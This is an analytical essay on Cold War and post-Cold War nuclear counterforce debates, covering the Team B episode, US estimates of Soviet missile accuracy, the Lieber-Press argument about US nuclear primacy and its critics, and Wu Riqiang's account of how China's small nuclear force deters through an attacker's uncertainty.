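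In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence agreed that outside review was legitimate and that some of the criticisms were valid, especially on technical questions. But it found that the panel on objectives reflected "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", which made the panel's contribution less useful. The organizers had appointed nobody to argue that the agencies were overstating the threat, so the competition could only push the estimates toward a greater threat.

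Another critic, quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel*, went further and described the exercise as a project of conservatives who wanted to end détente and arms control. Pipes objected that the critics attacked his panel's motives without asking whether its main conclusion was true. That was a fair complaint about what they wrote in 1977, but later evidence mostly counts against the conclusion. Former Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War described a 1968 Defense Ministry study showing that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Official ideology held that the country could survive such a war, but the officials said nobody in the leadership believed this. Their account supports Team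 B's warning against assuming that others think as Americans do, but it suggests that Soviet public doctrine was a poor guide to Soviet beliefs. Retired officials may describe their past intentions too favorably, so the technical records matter more.

### From accuracy to surviving silos

The formula for landing within a given distance of the aim point also gives the chance that one warhead destroys its target, called the single-shot kill probability:

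1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

LR is the lethal radius, the distance within which the warhead destroys the silo. When LR equals the CEP, the probability of destroying the silo is one half. LR depends on the warhead's explosive power and the silo's strength. A warhead must be eight times as powerful to destroy the same silo from twice as far away, so halving the CEP helps the attacker as much as an eightfold increase in power.

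With an illustrative LR of 300 meters and a CEP of 250 meters, the ratio is 1.2, its square is 1.44, and the kill probability is 0.63. With a CEP of 400 meters, the kill probability is 0.32. If the attacker sends two independent warheads at each of 1,000 silos, about 136 silos survive in the first case (1,000 × 0.37²) and 458 in the second (1,000 × 0.68²). Increasing the CEP by 150 meters, a difference too small for any satellite to detect, more than triples the number of surviving silos.

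These figures assume that every warhead arrives and explodes. If 85 percent do, as Podvig assumes, the kill probabilities fall to 0.54 and 0.27, and the survivors rise to 215 and 526. Those survivor counts also assume that the two warheads aimed at each silo come from different missiles. If both come from the same missile and it fails, the silo isn't attacked, and the number of survivors in the more accurate case rises to 265.

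The attacker also faces the problem of fratricide, in which the first warhead's explosion can disable the second through radiation, blast or the debris it throws into the air. In the extreme case where this always happens, the second warhead is useful only if the first was a dud.

| Assumptions, with LR 300 m and two warheads per silo | Survivors at CEP 250 m | Survivors at CEP 400 m |
|---|---|---|
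| Every warhead works | 136 | 458 |
| 85% of warheads work | 215 | 526 |
| 85% work, and the first explosion always disables the second warhead | 383 | 684 |

A careful attacker could reduce fratricide by timing the arrivals, so the last row is a limit rather than a forecast. But no one had ever tried to time 2,000 explosions across a continent, and the projection of 17 surviving missiles made almost no allowance for such problems. If 15 percent of warheads failed independently, about 22 silos would survive even if every other warhead hit perfectly, unless the attacker could identify the failures and send replacements.

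### Estimating accuracy from test flights

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance to its engineers, including readings from its guidance instruments. American ships and listening posts recorded what they could of this telemetry, and radars tracked the warheads as they fell toward the Kamchatka peninsula. The Americans did not know exactly where the Soviets had aimed, so they could not measure the misses directly. They had to estimate the instruments' accuracy from the telemetry and then calculate how far the errors would carry a warhead off course.

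An invented example shows how fragile the result is. Suppose that guidance errors contribute 200 meters to a missile's CEP, warhead release errors 100 meters, and atmospheric reentry 150 meters. If the errors are independent, analysts add their squares and take the square root, which gives about 270 meters. If the guidance error is really 350 meters, the total is about 390 meters. By misjudging the guidance instruments alone, analysts could conclude that a missile can reliably destroy silos when it cannot.

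Even a perfect measurement of the tests would have left some doubt about how accurate the missiles would be in an attack. Soviet test flights covered about 6,300 kilometers, while Soviet and American missile bases were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometers apart. Podvig notes that the test CEP would need adjusting for the longer flight, and that the details needed to do so are not available. The formula also assumes that misses scatter evenly around the target. If an unmeasured effect on the untried Arctic route shifted all the warheads in one direction, they would miss together, and a second warhead would add much less than the formula implies.

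When the Soviets began deploying the new missiles in 1974, the American agencies agreed that the missiles' CEP was no better than about 470 meters. They expected the next generation, due in the early 1980s, to reach 280 meters. After the 1976 exercise, estimates of the existing missiles' CEP were generally about 400 meters. Podvig considers this change minor by itself. But in October 1977 the Soviets began testing improved versions of the SS-18 and SS-19, and the analysts apparently decided that the next generation had arrived early. They estimated the improved versions' CEP at 220 to 280 meters.

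If Podvig is right about that step, the analysts combined the fact that the Soviets had started testing sooner than expected with an American forecast of a later model's accuracy. The early tests did not show that the missiles were that accurate. Most of the Soviet changes were to the guidance system and to the stage that aims and releases the warheads, so they were hard to judge from outside.

By 1981 the agencies estimated that two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force "in a well-executed strike", and about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. A strike that goes well is close to the worst case for the defender. The CIA's retrospective chapter *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* acknowledges that estimators sometimes offered worst-case judgments alongside or instead of the most likely ones.

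### The revision of 1985 and the Soviet records

In 1985 the CIA lowered its estimate of the SS-19's accuracy. Michael Gordon's *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19* reported that the agency had raised the missile's CEP by "better than a third", to around 400 meters, which implies an earlier figure of about 300 meters. Podvig cites another account, in which the CEP rose from 0.12 to 0.21 nautical miles, or from about 220 meters to 390. The two accounts differ mainly on the old estimate. A State Department official told Gordon that the SS-19 was "no longer a silo killer", and a Pentagon official said that even two warheads would give low confidence of destroying a silo. Using three per silo would have taken 3,000 warheads, but the whole SS-19 force carried 2,160.

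The Defense Intelligence Agency rejected the new figure in a footnote to the estimate. The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985) reports that the agencies generally had the same observations of Soviet tests but interpreted them differently. By then the old figure had already influenced policy. After the 1977 estimate, American arms negotiators accepted an overall limit on missiles with multiple warheads, including the SS-19, and set aside their effort to limit missile size and destructive power, which had been aimed at the SS-18. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, often cited the accuracy of both missiles when arguing for the MX, a new American ICBM.

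Pentagon officials answered that the revision changed little, because the 308 SS-18s carried 3,080 warheads, enough to aim three at every Minuteman silo. This answer was sound if the SS-18 was as accurate as they thought. With the illustrative LR, three working warheads per silo would leave about 92 silos intact at a CEP of 280 meters and about 255 at a CEP of 370 meters.

The Soviet figure for the improved SS-18 was 370 meters. Podvig found it in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defense industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, which are now at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The table compares the Soviet figures with the American ones and shows how many of 1,000 silos would survive two working warheads each at an LR of 300 meters.

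| SS-18 and SS-19 missiles | CEP in American estimates | CEP in Soviet documents | Survivors, American CEP | Survivors, Soviet CEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First versions, from 1974 | 470 m, then 400 m | 650–700 m | 568, then 458 | 744–775 |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m | 76–204 | 361–509 |

So even the agencies' estimate from before Team B overstated the accuracy of the first missiles, and the revision after 1976 made the error larger. The Soviets eventually reached an accuracy of 220 meters, but with missiles they decided to develop only in 1983 and deployed in 1988.

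Podvig also ran his own exchange model with the Soviet accuracies and the actual mix of missiles and warheads, assuming 85 percent reliability and no fratricide. He concluded that even in 1991 the Soviet Union had barely reached the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had credited it with a decade earlier. His statement that the Soviet force "never" could destroy most of the Minuteman missiles is hard to reconcile with that result for 1991, but it fits the years of the controversy. He acknowledges that simple models like his tend, if anything, to understate what an attacker can do. But when he put the American accuracy figures into the same model, its results agreed with the official projections, so the gap between his estimates and the official ones comes mainly from the inputs.

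The agencies had also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. In 1978 they calculated that about 650 Soviet ICBMs could survive an American first strike. Podvig puts the number at about 300 for 1979. His figure is lower because 41 percent of the silos were still weak and the strongest could withstand 1,500 pounds per square inch, while American estimates ran to 5,000 and higher. The agencies thus expected too many Soviet silos and too few American ones to survive an attack.

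The records also contain evidence about Soviet intentions. The Soviets spent heavily on making missiles able to launch after a nuclear attack, and on mobile missiles that an enemy would struggle to find. Between 1978 and 1980 they tested a warhead that could steer itself to its target, then shelved it. Podvig thinks it unlikely that a country seeking a first-strike capability would have shelved such a warhead. The argument has some force, but a program can stall for many reasons besides strategy, and the Soviets revived this one in 1984, though they never deployed the result.

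### The submarines and bombers

The calculation of surviving silos left out American submarines at sea, which ICBMs could not target, and bombers that could take off on warning. According to Podvig, who cites a 1980 American estimate, the submarines and bombers alone could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by value, and the ICBMs that survived an attack could largely do the same. The calculation also assumed that the president would not launch the Minuteman missiles during the half hour or so that Soviet warheads took to arrive, which Soviet planners could not count on.

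Those who believed in the window of vulnerability took the submarines into account, but argued that American submarine missiles of the time were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos and that bombers would arrive hours later. After losing its ICBMs, the United States could therefore retaliate quickly only against cities, and the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities in return. A president facing that choice might decide not to retaliate at all. Nitze had made a version of this argument in the article "Deterring Our Deterrent". On this view, the ICBM gap could be decisive even though the United States kept thousands of other warheads, because using them would invite its own destruction.

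The argument is coherent, but it requires Soviet leaders to risk their country on an American president's restraint after more than 2,000 nuclear explosions on American soil, and to trust that a first strike they could never rehearse would work as calculated. Many proponents did not expect an attack. They feared that a Soviet Union that looked superior would take more risks in a crisis, and Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary in 1976, warned of "peacetime and crisis leverage". But Soviet leaders would take those risks only if they believed in their advantage, and their planners had their own test results to judge it by. The 1981 article *Soviet Vulnerabilities* in Air & Space Forces Magazine observed that the thesis was exclusively Western and that its supporters could cite no Soviet authority for it.

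In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the new MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos.

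## The claim of American nuclear primacy, 2006

The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The End of MAD?* (2006) that the United States was close to being able to destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. Their analysis included submarines and bombers, which had been left out of the calculations behind the window of vulnerability, the earlier fear of a Soviet first strike.

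"The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy", published in *Foreign Affairs*, said a country has nuclear primacy if it could conceivably disarm any other major power, whether or not it would ever try. According to the article, American weapons had steadily improved since the Cold War, the Russian force had eroded, and China was modernizing very slowly. The full paper appeared in *International Security*.

The missile-gap forecasts and the 1970s estimates of Soviet accuracy were secret when officials argued over them. Lieber and Press worked from unclassified data and published their assumptions, so critics could challenge each step.

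### How the model worked

Lieber and Press built a simple model of a nuclear exchange. They chose Russia as the hard case, though they thought the United States was improving its weapons mainly with China in mind. Their list of 799 targets covered missile silos, the garrisons of truck-mounted ICBMs, submarine ports and bomber bases. They assigned 2,890 American warheads to these targets, or about 3.6 each.

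In the *Foreign Affairs* version, Lieber and Press explained that they assigned the most accurate weapons to the hardest targets, and the fastest-arriving ones to the Russian forces that could react most quickly. They also assigned at least one submarine-launched warhead or stealthy cruise missile to every Russian weapon system, because they believed Russia would have great difficulty detecting these. They then calculated kill probabilities with the standard formulas, allowing for weapons that fail.

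The model also assumed that the attack came on an ordinary day, with Russia's submarines in port, its bombers on a few runways and its mobile missiles in their garrisons. It assumed that Russia launched nothing before the first American warheads arrived.

Under these conditions, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and ICBM. Lieber and Press reported the same outcome when they made American weapons 20 percent less accurate, cut reliability to 70 percent, or made Russian silos 50 percent stronger. They added that these results did not guarantee success in a real attack.

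Lieber and Press did not advise a strike. They wrote that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal "would still likely fail", and they took no position on whether the benefits of primacy outweighed its costs and risks. Press himself favored a more restrained foreign policy and thought the dangers probably outweighed the benefits. He said they had published the article to get Americans to debate whether to keep improving these weapons.

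Schwarz (2006) reports in *The Perils of Nuclear Primacy* that Lieber and Press had presented the model at the Council on Foreign Relations the previous October, and that most of the leading civilian defense analysts had vetted it. Such a review can confirm that the formulas are right, but it is less useful for establishing how often a Russian missile regiment leaves its garrison, which few people outside Russia knew.

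### Few survivors, or none

Earlier exchange models estimated how many missiles would survive. Lieber and Press made the more demanding claim that perhaps none would. The average number of survivors is a poor guide to how likely that is.

Suppose an attacker has 300 targets and destroys each with a probability of 0.99. On average, three survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 300, the attacker would have to destroy each with a probability of about 0.9998.

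An invented example shows how the three sensitivity tests change these numbers. The attacker fires four warheads at each of 300 silos, 80 percent of the warheads work, and the lethal radius is twice the CEP. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. In the third row, the stronger silo reduces the lethal radius by about an eighth.

| Assumption changed | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Silos expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
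|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 1.2 | 31% |
| Warheads 20% less accurate | 68% | 3.0 | 5% |
| Silos 50% stronger | 70% | 2.3 | 10% |
| 70% of warheads work | 66% | 4.2 | 1.5% |

In every row, the attacker destroys more than 98 percent of the silos, but the chance of destroying all of them falls from about one in three to between one in ten and one in seventy. Because the formula yields probabilities, a statement that every weapon "would be destroyed" can only mean that the expected number of survivors was close to zero.

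As in the Minuteman calculations, some targets would survive because of duds, even if every working warhead hit. If Lieber and Press had spread their 2,890 warheads evenly over the 799 targets, each would have received three or four, and with 70 percent reliability about 12 targets would have survived. A planner could do better by concentrating warheads on the weapons that could retaliate, and some of the surviving targets might not be weapons. Even so, the result depends more on the number of warheads assigned to each silo, submarine and garrison than on the total.

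All of these calculations assume that each target is hit or missed independently of the others, but some errors affect many warheads at once. If the Americans think that a regiment of nine mobile missiles is in its garrison when it is in a forest, all the warheads aimed at the garrison miss all nine, and sending more would not help. If there is a 10 percent chance that the list of locations is wrong somewhere, the chance of destroying everything cannot exceed 90 percent, however good the weapons are. One missed submarine could defeat the purpose of the attack, because a Russian Delta IV carries 16 missiles, or 64 warheads at four per missile.

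Shared errors can also make complete success more likely than the average suggests. An attack might have a 99 percent chance of destroying all 300 targets and a 1 percent chance that Russia detects it and launches everything. The average number of survivors is again three, but the chance that none survive is 99 percent, compared with 5 percent if each target's survival were independent. An analyst therefore can't conclude much from the average without knowing whether targets would survive separately or together. The difference also matters to a president, because the rare failure in the second case would put 300 missiles in flight.

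### What condition Russian forces were in

Critics attacked the evidence of Russian decline first. Lieber and Press had pointed out that Russia had 39 percent fewer long-range bombers, 58 percent fewer ICBMs and 80 percent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union in its last days. In *Open to question*, a reply published in *Foreign Affairs*, Pavel Podvig (2006) called this "one-sided" because the United States had cut its own bombers by 66 percent, its ICBMs by 50 percent and its missile submarines by more than half. Both countries were shrinking enormous Cold War arsenals, and the size of the cuts did not show that the remaining forces were in bad shape.

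Lieber and Press answered that the American force was smaller but deadlier, and that a shorter list of Russian targets made a first strike easier. They were right about the second point. Russia had 1,398 land-based missiles in 1990, and Podvig agreed that it might have as few as 150 by the end of the decade. If an attacker has a 0.99 probability of destroying each missile, about 14 of the 1,398 survive on average, and there is practically no chance of destroying them all. With 150 missiles, one or two survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all is about 22 percent. Two sides that disarm at the same rate can therefore make a first strike more tempting without improving any weapon. But this argument depends on how many targets are left, which the percentages Lieber and Press quoted do not show.

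Podvig also objected to their description of Russian weapons. They had written that failed tests had "stymied" the Topol-M, Russia's newest ICBM, but only one of its 15 test flights had failed. They noted that more than 80 percent of the silo-based missiles had exceeded their original service lives, but those were often only seven to ten years, and Russia had successfully fired missiles that had spent 25 years or more in their silos. Some of the submarine missile failures they cited involved old models that Russia was already replacing.

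Podvig's case was weaker on submarines. He described the new Bulava missile program as "quite successful so far", based on two successful flights in 2005. The Bulava then failed three times before the end of 2006, although Russia eventually deployed it. Podvig also argued that the Russian navy was doing well by its own modest standards. Lieber and Press replied that a submarine tied to a dock is vulnerable whatever its navy's standards, which is hard to dispute.

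About half of the 150 missiles expected by 2010 would probably be mobile, carried on trucks. Lieber and Press had dismissed these missiles because they "rarely patrol". Podvig replied that very little was known about patrol rates. He thought that no more than a quarter of the missiles were meant to be in the field in peacetime and that the real rate might well be lower, but that it was a stretch to assume zero.

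Lieber and Press conceded that there was little solid evidence about mobile missile patrols. They had relied on interviews with a few specialists, who told them that at times no mobile missiles seemed to be on patrol. They were not claiming that the missiles never left their garrisons. They also noted that Podvig himself had modeled an American attack in which most of the mobile missiles were in garrison and the few others had already been located.

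A quarter of 75 mobile missiles is about 19, enough to ruin a disarming strike. Even an average close to zero would not settle the matter, because the missiles deploy in regiments of nine. If one regiment is out half the time, the average is four or five missiles, but on any given day there are either nine or none. An attacker who can choose when to strike needs only one day when no missiles are out, but must know when that day has come. Likewise, a navy that sends out a single submarine for two 60-day patrols a year has nothing at sea for two-thirds of the time. Infrequent patrols therefore support the claim that Russia was sometimes exposed, provided that American intelligence could recognize when.

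Lieber and Press called Russia's early warning system "a mess". They thought missiles fired from submarines in the Pacific could fly through a gap in its eastern radar coverage, and that Russian leaders "probably would not know of the attack until the warheads detonated." Podvig called this scenario "simply impossible", because missiles launched from the Pacific could not reach all the targets of a first strike.

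He also tried to reproduce their published trajectories. Nearly every missile he simulated from their launch positions crossed the beam of a radar at Pechora, in the north, or Mishelevka, in Siberia. He suspected that their inputs differed from his. Their map put the Pechora radar too far north and gave it a field of view of less than 90 degrees, while he believed it was about 110. Even a missile that passed between the two radars on its way to the ICBM base at Dombarovskiy would enter the view of a radar near Moscow about 12 minutes before impact. Russia would get about as much warning of a missile launched off Norway.

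Lieber and Press said they had taken the gap from published diagrams, including some of Podvig's own from 2002, and were not yet convinced it was as narrow as he now thought. In case he was right, they proposed another plan, in which submarines in the Pacific would attack targets east of Moscow, and stealth bombers and stealthy cruise missiles would attack those in the west. They added, again citing Podvig's research, that Russian leaders distrusted their warning system so much that they would probably not launch on warning anyway.

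That last reply shifts the claim from a question of radar geometry, which better data can answer, to a guess about whether a Russian president under extreme pressure would wait during those 12 minutes. The alternative plan also has a weakness. The bombers and cruise missiles would have to fly undetected for hours and arrive at nearly the same time as the ballistic missiles, because the first explosion would end the surprise.

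### Does assuming surprise decide the result?

*The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007) debated Lieber and Press's paper in *International Security* the following winter. James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School made the main objection to the method, arguing that its assumptions "determine the outcome of the exchange." Lieber and Press assumed that the Russians would be at their weakest and that nobody would detect American preparations. An attack on a Russia that cannot respond has the same outcome as an attack on a Russia with no nuclear weapons.

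Wirtz accepted that surprise attacks happen and usually succeed, but he doubted that one against Russia would ever be both possible and tempting. In calm times the Russian force might be vulnerable, but no American president would have a reason to attack it. A crisis might provide a reason, but it would also lead Russia to move some mobile missiles out of their garrisons and send a few submarines to sea, and by the arithmetic above, one submarine would be enough.

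Lieber and Press agreed that an attack out of the blue was very unlikely, and said they could not imagine a Russian-American crisis in the near future serious enough for nuclear threats. But they did not expect Russia to accept being vulnerable in peacetime, because great powers seldom leave their forces open to surprise attack and Russians remembered the German invasion of June 1941. They also doubted that a late alert would keep working, because Russian submarine crews were losing the skills needed to evade pursuit while the United States was getting better at finding submarines and mobile launchers. They thought the alert itself could be dangerous, particularly for China, because a country that rushes its missiles out of their garrisons during a crisis may look as if it is about to use them, and so give the other side a reason to strike first.

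Lieber and Press could answer two of Wirtz's other criticisms. He wrote that an assessment should not assume American weapons "will work perfectly", but they had varied both accuracy and reliability. He also thought the attack would use up nearly all American warheads and leave the country behind Britain, France or China. Lieber and Press replied that more than 350 deployed strategic warheads would remain available immediately and more than 1,000 within days. They did not specifically answer a footnote in which he noted that the model did not target Russian command posts and that bombers might need several sorties over several days, which could give the survivors time to organize some retaliation. In *Foreign Affairs* they had said that a real war plan might well attack command posts first, which would help the attacker but would also require more things to go right.

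Whether the charge of one-sidedness is fair depends largely on which question the model is used to answer. If the question is whether the Russian force, as it stood on an ordinary day in 2006, could survive a well-executed surprise attack, the analyst has to hold Russian behavior fixed, because that behavior is part of the question. The question is reasonable, since states build survivable forces so that they do not have to rely on warning, and American planners asked the same question about their own missiles and bombers throughout the Cold War.

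Wirtz objected that if the model gave Russia the same advantages, the result would look like Russian primacy. But he added that American submarines at sea would survive. Those submarines alone could destroy Russia as a functioning country, so the assumption of surprise favored the attacker but did not create the whole difference between the two forces.

The paper's title raised a much larger question, whether mutual assured destruction was ending. The answer depends on the chance that the attack would be a surprise, the chance that the Americans would know where every target was, and, if both held, the chance that their weapons would destroy them all. Suppose the first two chances are 90 percent each and the third is 95 percent. The attack then has a 77 percent chance of complete success (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95), and there is about a one in four chance of nuclear retaliation. Lieber and Press used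 their model to estimate only the third chance, and tested that estimate carefully. They based the other two on a judgment about Russian negligence. Their claim that a surprise attack had "a reasonable chance of success" relied on all three.

### What the advantage would be worth

Tom Sauer, a political scientist at the University of Antwerp, thought the number of weapons that survived a first strike mattered little. He argued that one accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough to deter an attack, since he could hardly imagine an American interest worth the destruction of a major city. Wirtz went further, saying that even a remote possibility of retaliation would deter nearly anyone.

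Wirtz also cited an older study, which estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads, aimed to kill as many Americans as possible, would promptly cause 25 million to 66 million deaths. That is an average of 250,000 to 660,000 per warhead, and the first few would kill more than average because they would go to the largest cities. Wirtz used another older study, of a larger strike on Soviet forces, to estimate that the attack in the model would kill or injure roughly 25 million Russians.

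Lieber and Press thought their critics had too much faith in cautious leaders. Germany risked far more than one city in 1914 and again in 1939, and Japan attacked a country with several times its economic output. These cases show that governments take terrible risks, but most of those leaders hoped for a short war and did not know how destructive it would be. The loss of a city to a nuclear warhead would be immediate and easy to foresee.

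Their evidence from the 1950s fits better. American strategy then called for an enormous nuclear attack on the whole Communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe appeared imminent. American leaders thought they could probably win without retaliation against the United States. They were never certain, but they kept the plan until they expected retaliation to destroy several American cities. They accepted a small risk of retaliation to avoid losing Europe, though, which is a different motive from attacking Russia because the opportunity has appeared.

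Jeffrey Lantis of the College of Wooster asked what primacy had achieved. The United States had overwhelming nuclear superiority over Iraq, Iran and North Korea, yet Saddam Hussein was confident in the months before the 2003 war that the Americans would not dare to attack, and Iran and North Korea continued their nuclear programs. Lieber and Press answered that these disputes, apart from those over nuclear weapons, did not come close to involving vital American interests, and that primacy should matter most in a grave crisis. They cited the crises over Berlin between 1958 and 1961 and over Cuba in 1962, when Khrushchev backed down.

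So during the years of the missile gap, by Lieber and Press's account, the United States had the only nuclear primacy any country had yet achieved. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy asked his military chiefs whether they could still disarm the Soviet Union by surprise. He was told at a briefing in September 1963 that this was no longer possible.

The Cuban case is awkward for both sides of the argument. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles, but the United States had overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba as well as nuclear superiority, so his withdrawal does not show how much the nuclear advantage mattered. Lieber and Press themselves believed that he had sent the missiles largely to escape American primacy, which would mean that the advantage helped cause the crisis.

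### Whether Washington wanted it

The US Department of Defense also objected, in *Nuclear Exchange* (Flory, Payne and colleagues, 2006), published in *Foreign Affairs* that September. Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, wrote that the article contained "so many errors, on a topic of such gravity" that the department had to correct the record. He denied that the United States was deliberately giving its weapons the ability to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces. Keith Payne argued that the United States had never treated a preemptive first strike as a legitimate option.

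Although Podvig disagreed with Lieber and Press about much else, he thought they had the stronger argument in this exchange. A weapon accurate enough to destroy a silo can do so whatever its owner intends. But he thought they had weakened their case by presenting primacy as a deliberate policy. In his view, institutions founded during the Cold War kept making weapons more accurate and stealthier because that was what they knew how to do.

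Sauer gave a similar explanation, citing an episode from 1993 in which Defense Secretary Les Aspin wanted deep cuts in the arsenal but mid-level Pentagon officials failed to give him proposals for making them. Sauer also asked why a country pursuing primacy would help Russia safeguard its nuclear weapons, as the United States was doing. Lieber and Press answered that every administration since the 1960s had approved better counterforce weapons, although people and ideas had changed. Schwarz quoted a 2003 report in which RAND, a research organization that works for the US military, found that, beyond ordinary deterrence, the planned force made sense only as "a preemptive counterforce capability against Russia and China".

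The reason for the buildup doesn't change how many Russian weapons would survive, but an opponent who sees the buildup as planned is likely to respond more strongly than one who attributes it to habit.

### The reaction in Moscow

Russian officials and commentators took the article seriously. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Moscow, buzz over arms race II* reported that after the article appeared, President Vladimir Putin promised to raise weapons spending and keep the minimum force needed for deterrence. Vitaly Shlykov, a former Soviet military intelligence analyst, called the article "a major blow to Putin's prestige" and expected him to spend whatever was necessary. At a press conference, Alexei Arbatov, a Moscow arms control expert, repeated the percentages that Podvig had called one-sided.

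Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, wrote in the *Financial Times* that such "nuclear punditry" was dangerous and would push Russia into spending more on nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press replied that he had blamed them for publishing their findings without rebutting their main claims. Safranchuk's *Beyond MAD* (2006) described sharp and widespread criticism in Russia, where commentators quickly dismissed the article's logic and method and began speculating about why it had appeared. Among the exceptions was WPS's *A Nuclear Storm in a Teacup*, which argued that Russia ought to thank the two Americans for the warning.

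Lieber and Press cited the anger in Moscow as proof that Russian leaders worried about their vulnerability. It is some evidence of that, but Putin's promises are hard to interpret because Russian officials and weapons makers also had budgets to defend. Podvig expected them to use American developments to justify programs they already wanted. He thought many of them privately considered the existing force adequate, because even a chance of delivering something in retaliation was now enough to deter. In the early 1980s, the Soviet requirement had been to deliver 200 warheads.

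### The later versions of the argument

Lieber and Press had predicted that the balance would keep moving in America's favor, but Russia reversed much of the decay they had described. It never fell to 150 land-based missiles and still had more than 300 in the mid-2020s, many of them on trucks. It replaced the old mobile Topols with a newer missile, the Yars, deployed the Bulava missile on a new class of submarine, built a chain of new warning radars and began launching new warning satellites. These changes do not show that the calculation for 2006 was wrong, but they do show that a force weakened by neglect can recover within about a decade if its owner decides to pay for it.

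The two returned to the subject in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* in 2013 and in *International Security* in 2017, with "The New Era of Counterforce". By then their case depended much less on Russian neglect and much more on technology. They argued that better accuracy was undoing the protection of silos and that better sensors were making it harder to hide. In the 2017 article they estimated that an American ICBM warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo had risen from 54 percent in 1985 to 74 percent in 2017, and a submarine-launched warhead's chance from 9 percent to 80 percent. If an attacker sent two independent submarine-launched warheads at each of 100 silos, about 83 silos would have survived in 1985 and about four in 2017.

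An opponent cannot reverse that change by spending more on maintenance, but it can rely less on silos, as Russia has done with its mobile missiles. The dispute is then once more about how many of those missiles are out of their garrisons and whether anyone can find them.

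## China's ability to survive a first strike, 2013 to 2026

Lieber and Press asked whether an attacker could destroy every weapon that might be used to strike back. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control scholar and former missile engineer, asked the same question from the perspective of the country under attack. China's nuclear force was small and exposed, and by the standards American analysts had applied to the Soviet Union, China could not count on being able to retaliate. Wu wanted to explain how such a force could deter anyone.

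*Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) argued that China relied on an attacker's doubt that it could find and destroy every Chinese nuclear weapon. The paper said that Lieber and Press, who had argued that the United States could disarm China, ignored this doubt by assuming perfect American intelligence.

### Deterrence through doubt

Wu uses "first-strike uncertainty" to mean the probability that an attacker will suffer nuclear retaliation. A country has "assured retaliation" when that probability is close to 100 percent even after a surprise attack on an ordinary day. Wu lists four ways to achieve this: a very large arsenal, a quiet submarine always on patrol, silo-based missiles ready to launch on warning, and mobile missiles that keep moving at random.

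In 2013 China had roughly 240 warheads and noisy submarines. It stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, and its mobile missiles normally stayed in garrisons or underground. According to Wu, Chinese leaders accepted these weaknesses because they valued political control of the weapons more than survivability.

China tried to make up for these weaknesses by hiding its missiles. It camouflaged its silos, and mobile missile crews stopped and took cover when they learned a satellite was about to pass. China could never be sure that this worked, but an attacker could not be sure it had found every missile. Wu writes that the United States treats uncertainty as an enemy and builds more weapons to overcome it, while China treats it as an ally. He also thinks each side tends to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate while seeing its own weaknesses clearly, so both hold back.

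This leaves open how much doubt is enough to deter an attacker. China could drop a nuclear bomb from an aircraft by 1965, yet the Soviet Union made nuclear threats against it in 1969. Wu argues that Moscow and Washington began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only in the mid-1970s, after it deployed the DF-3, a mobile missile with a range of about 2,650 kilometers. Chinese leaders became confident in that ability about a decade later, when their missile units could launch without outside help. The delay fits Wu's claim that a country's opponents think its nuclear force is stronger than the country itself does.

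The history provides little evidence for a threshold, though. The Soviet Union did not carry out its threat in 1969, when China's force was at its weakest, and China's relations with the United States improved greatly in the 1970s for other reasons.

In *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), Cunningham and Fravel describe China's strategy as one of assured retaliation and warn that new American weapons could push China to enlarge its force or prepare to launch on warning. Their disagreement with Wu is partly about what China wanted versus what it had. Wu agrees that China was working to make its weapons more survivable, but he thinks its leaders believed uncertain retaliation was enough in the meantime.

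### Wu's model of a first strike

In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu used a simplified exchange model to estimate how well China could have retaliated against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found that retaliation was "far from assured" and concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low. About 50 Chinese missiles could reach the continental United States around 2010, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese nuclear modernization* (2019).

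A model can show that retaliation was uncertain, but not that Chinese leaders thought this was good enough. They may have wanted a better force and been unable to build one, as Wu says was true of quiet submarines. The stronger evidence for his view that they accepted uncertain retaliation is that China kept its warheads and missiles apart, a practice it could have ended fairly cheaply. In a talk about the model, Wu (2019) linked the low standard to the preference for political control behind this practice and to Chinese faith in the nuclear taboo, the widely shared sense that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable.

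An invented example shows how a defender's calculation works. A country has 45 missiles with one warhead each, 20 in silos and 25 on trucks. Of the missiles that survive an attack, 80 percent work, and the attacker's defenses stop half of the warheads launched. Each surviving missile therefore has a 40 percent chance of delivering its warhead. In every row of the table, the attacker has a 98 percent chance of destroying each silo, and each missile's outcome is independent of the others.

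| Condition of the trucks | Missiles expected to survive | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| In garrison; attacker destroys 98% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 30% |
| Dispersed; attacker destroys 60% | 10.4 | 4.2 | 99% |
| Dispersed; attacker destroys 20% | 20.4 | 8.2 | over 99% |
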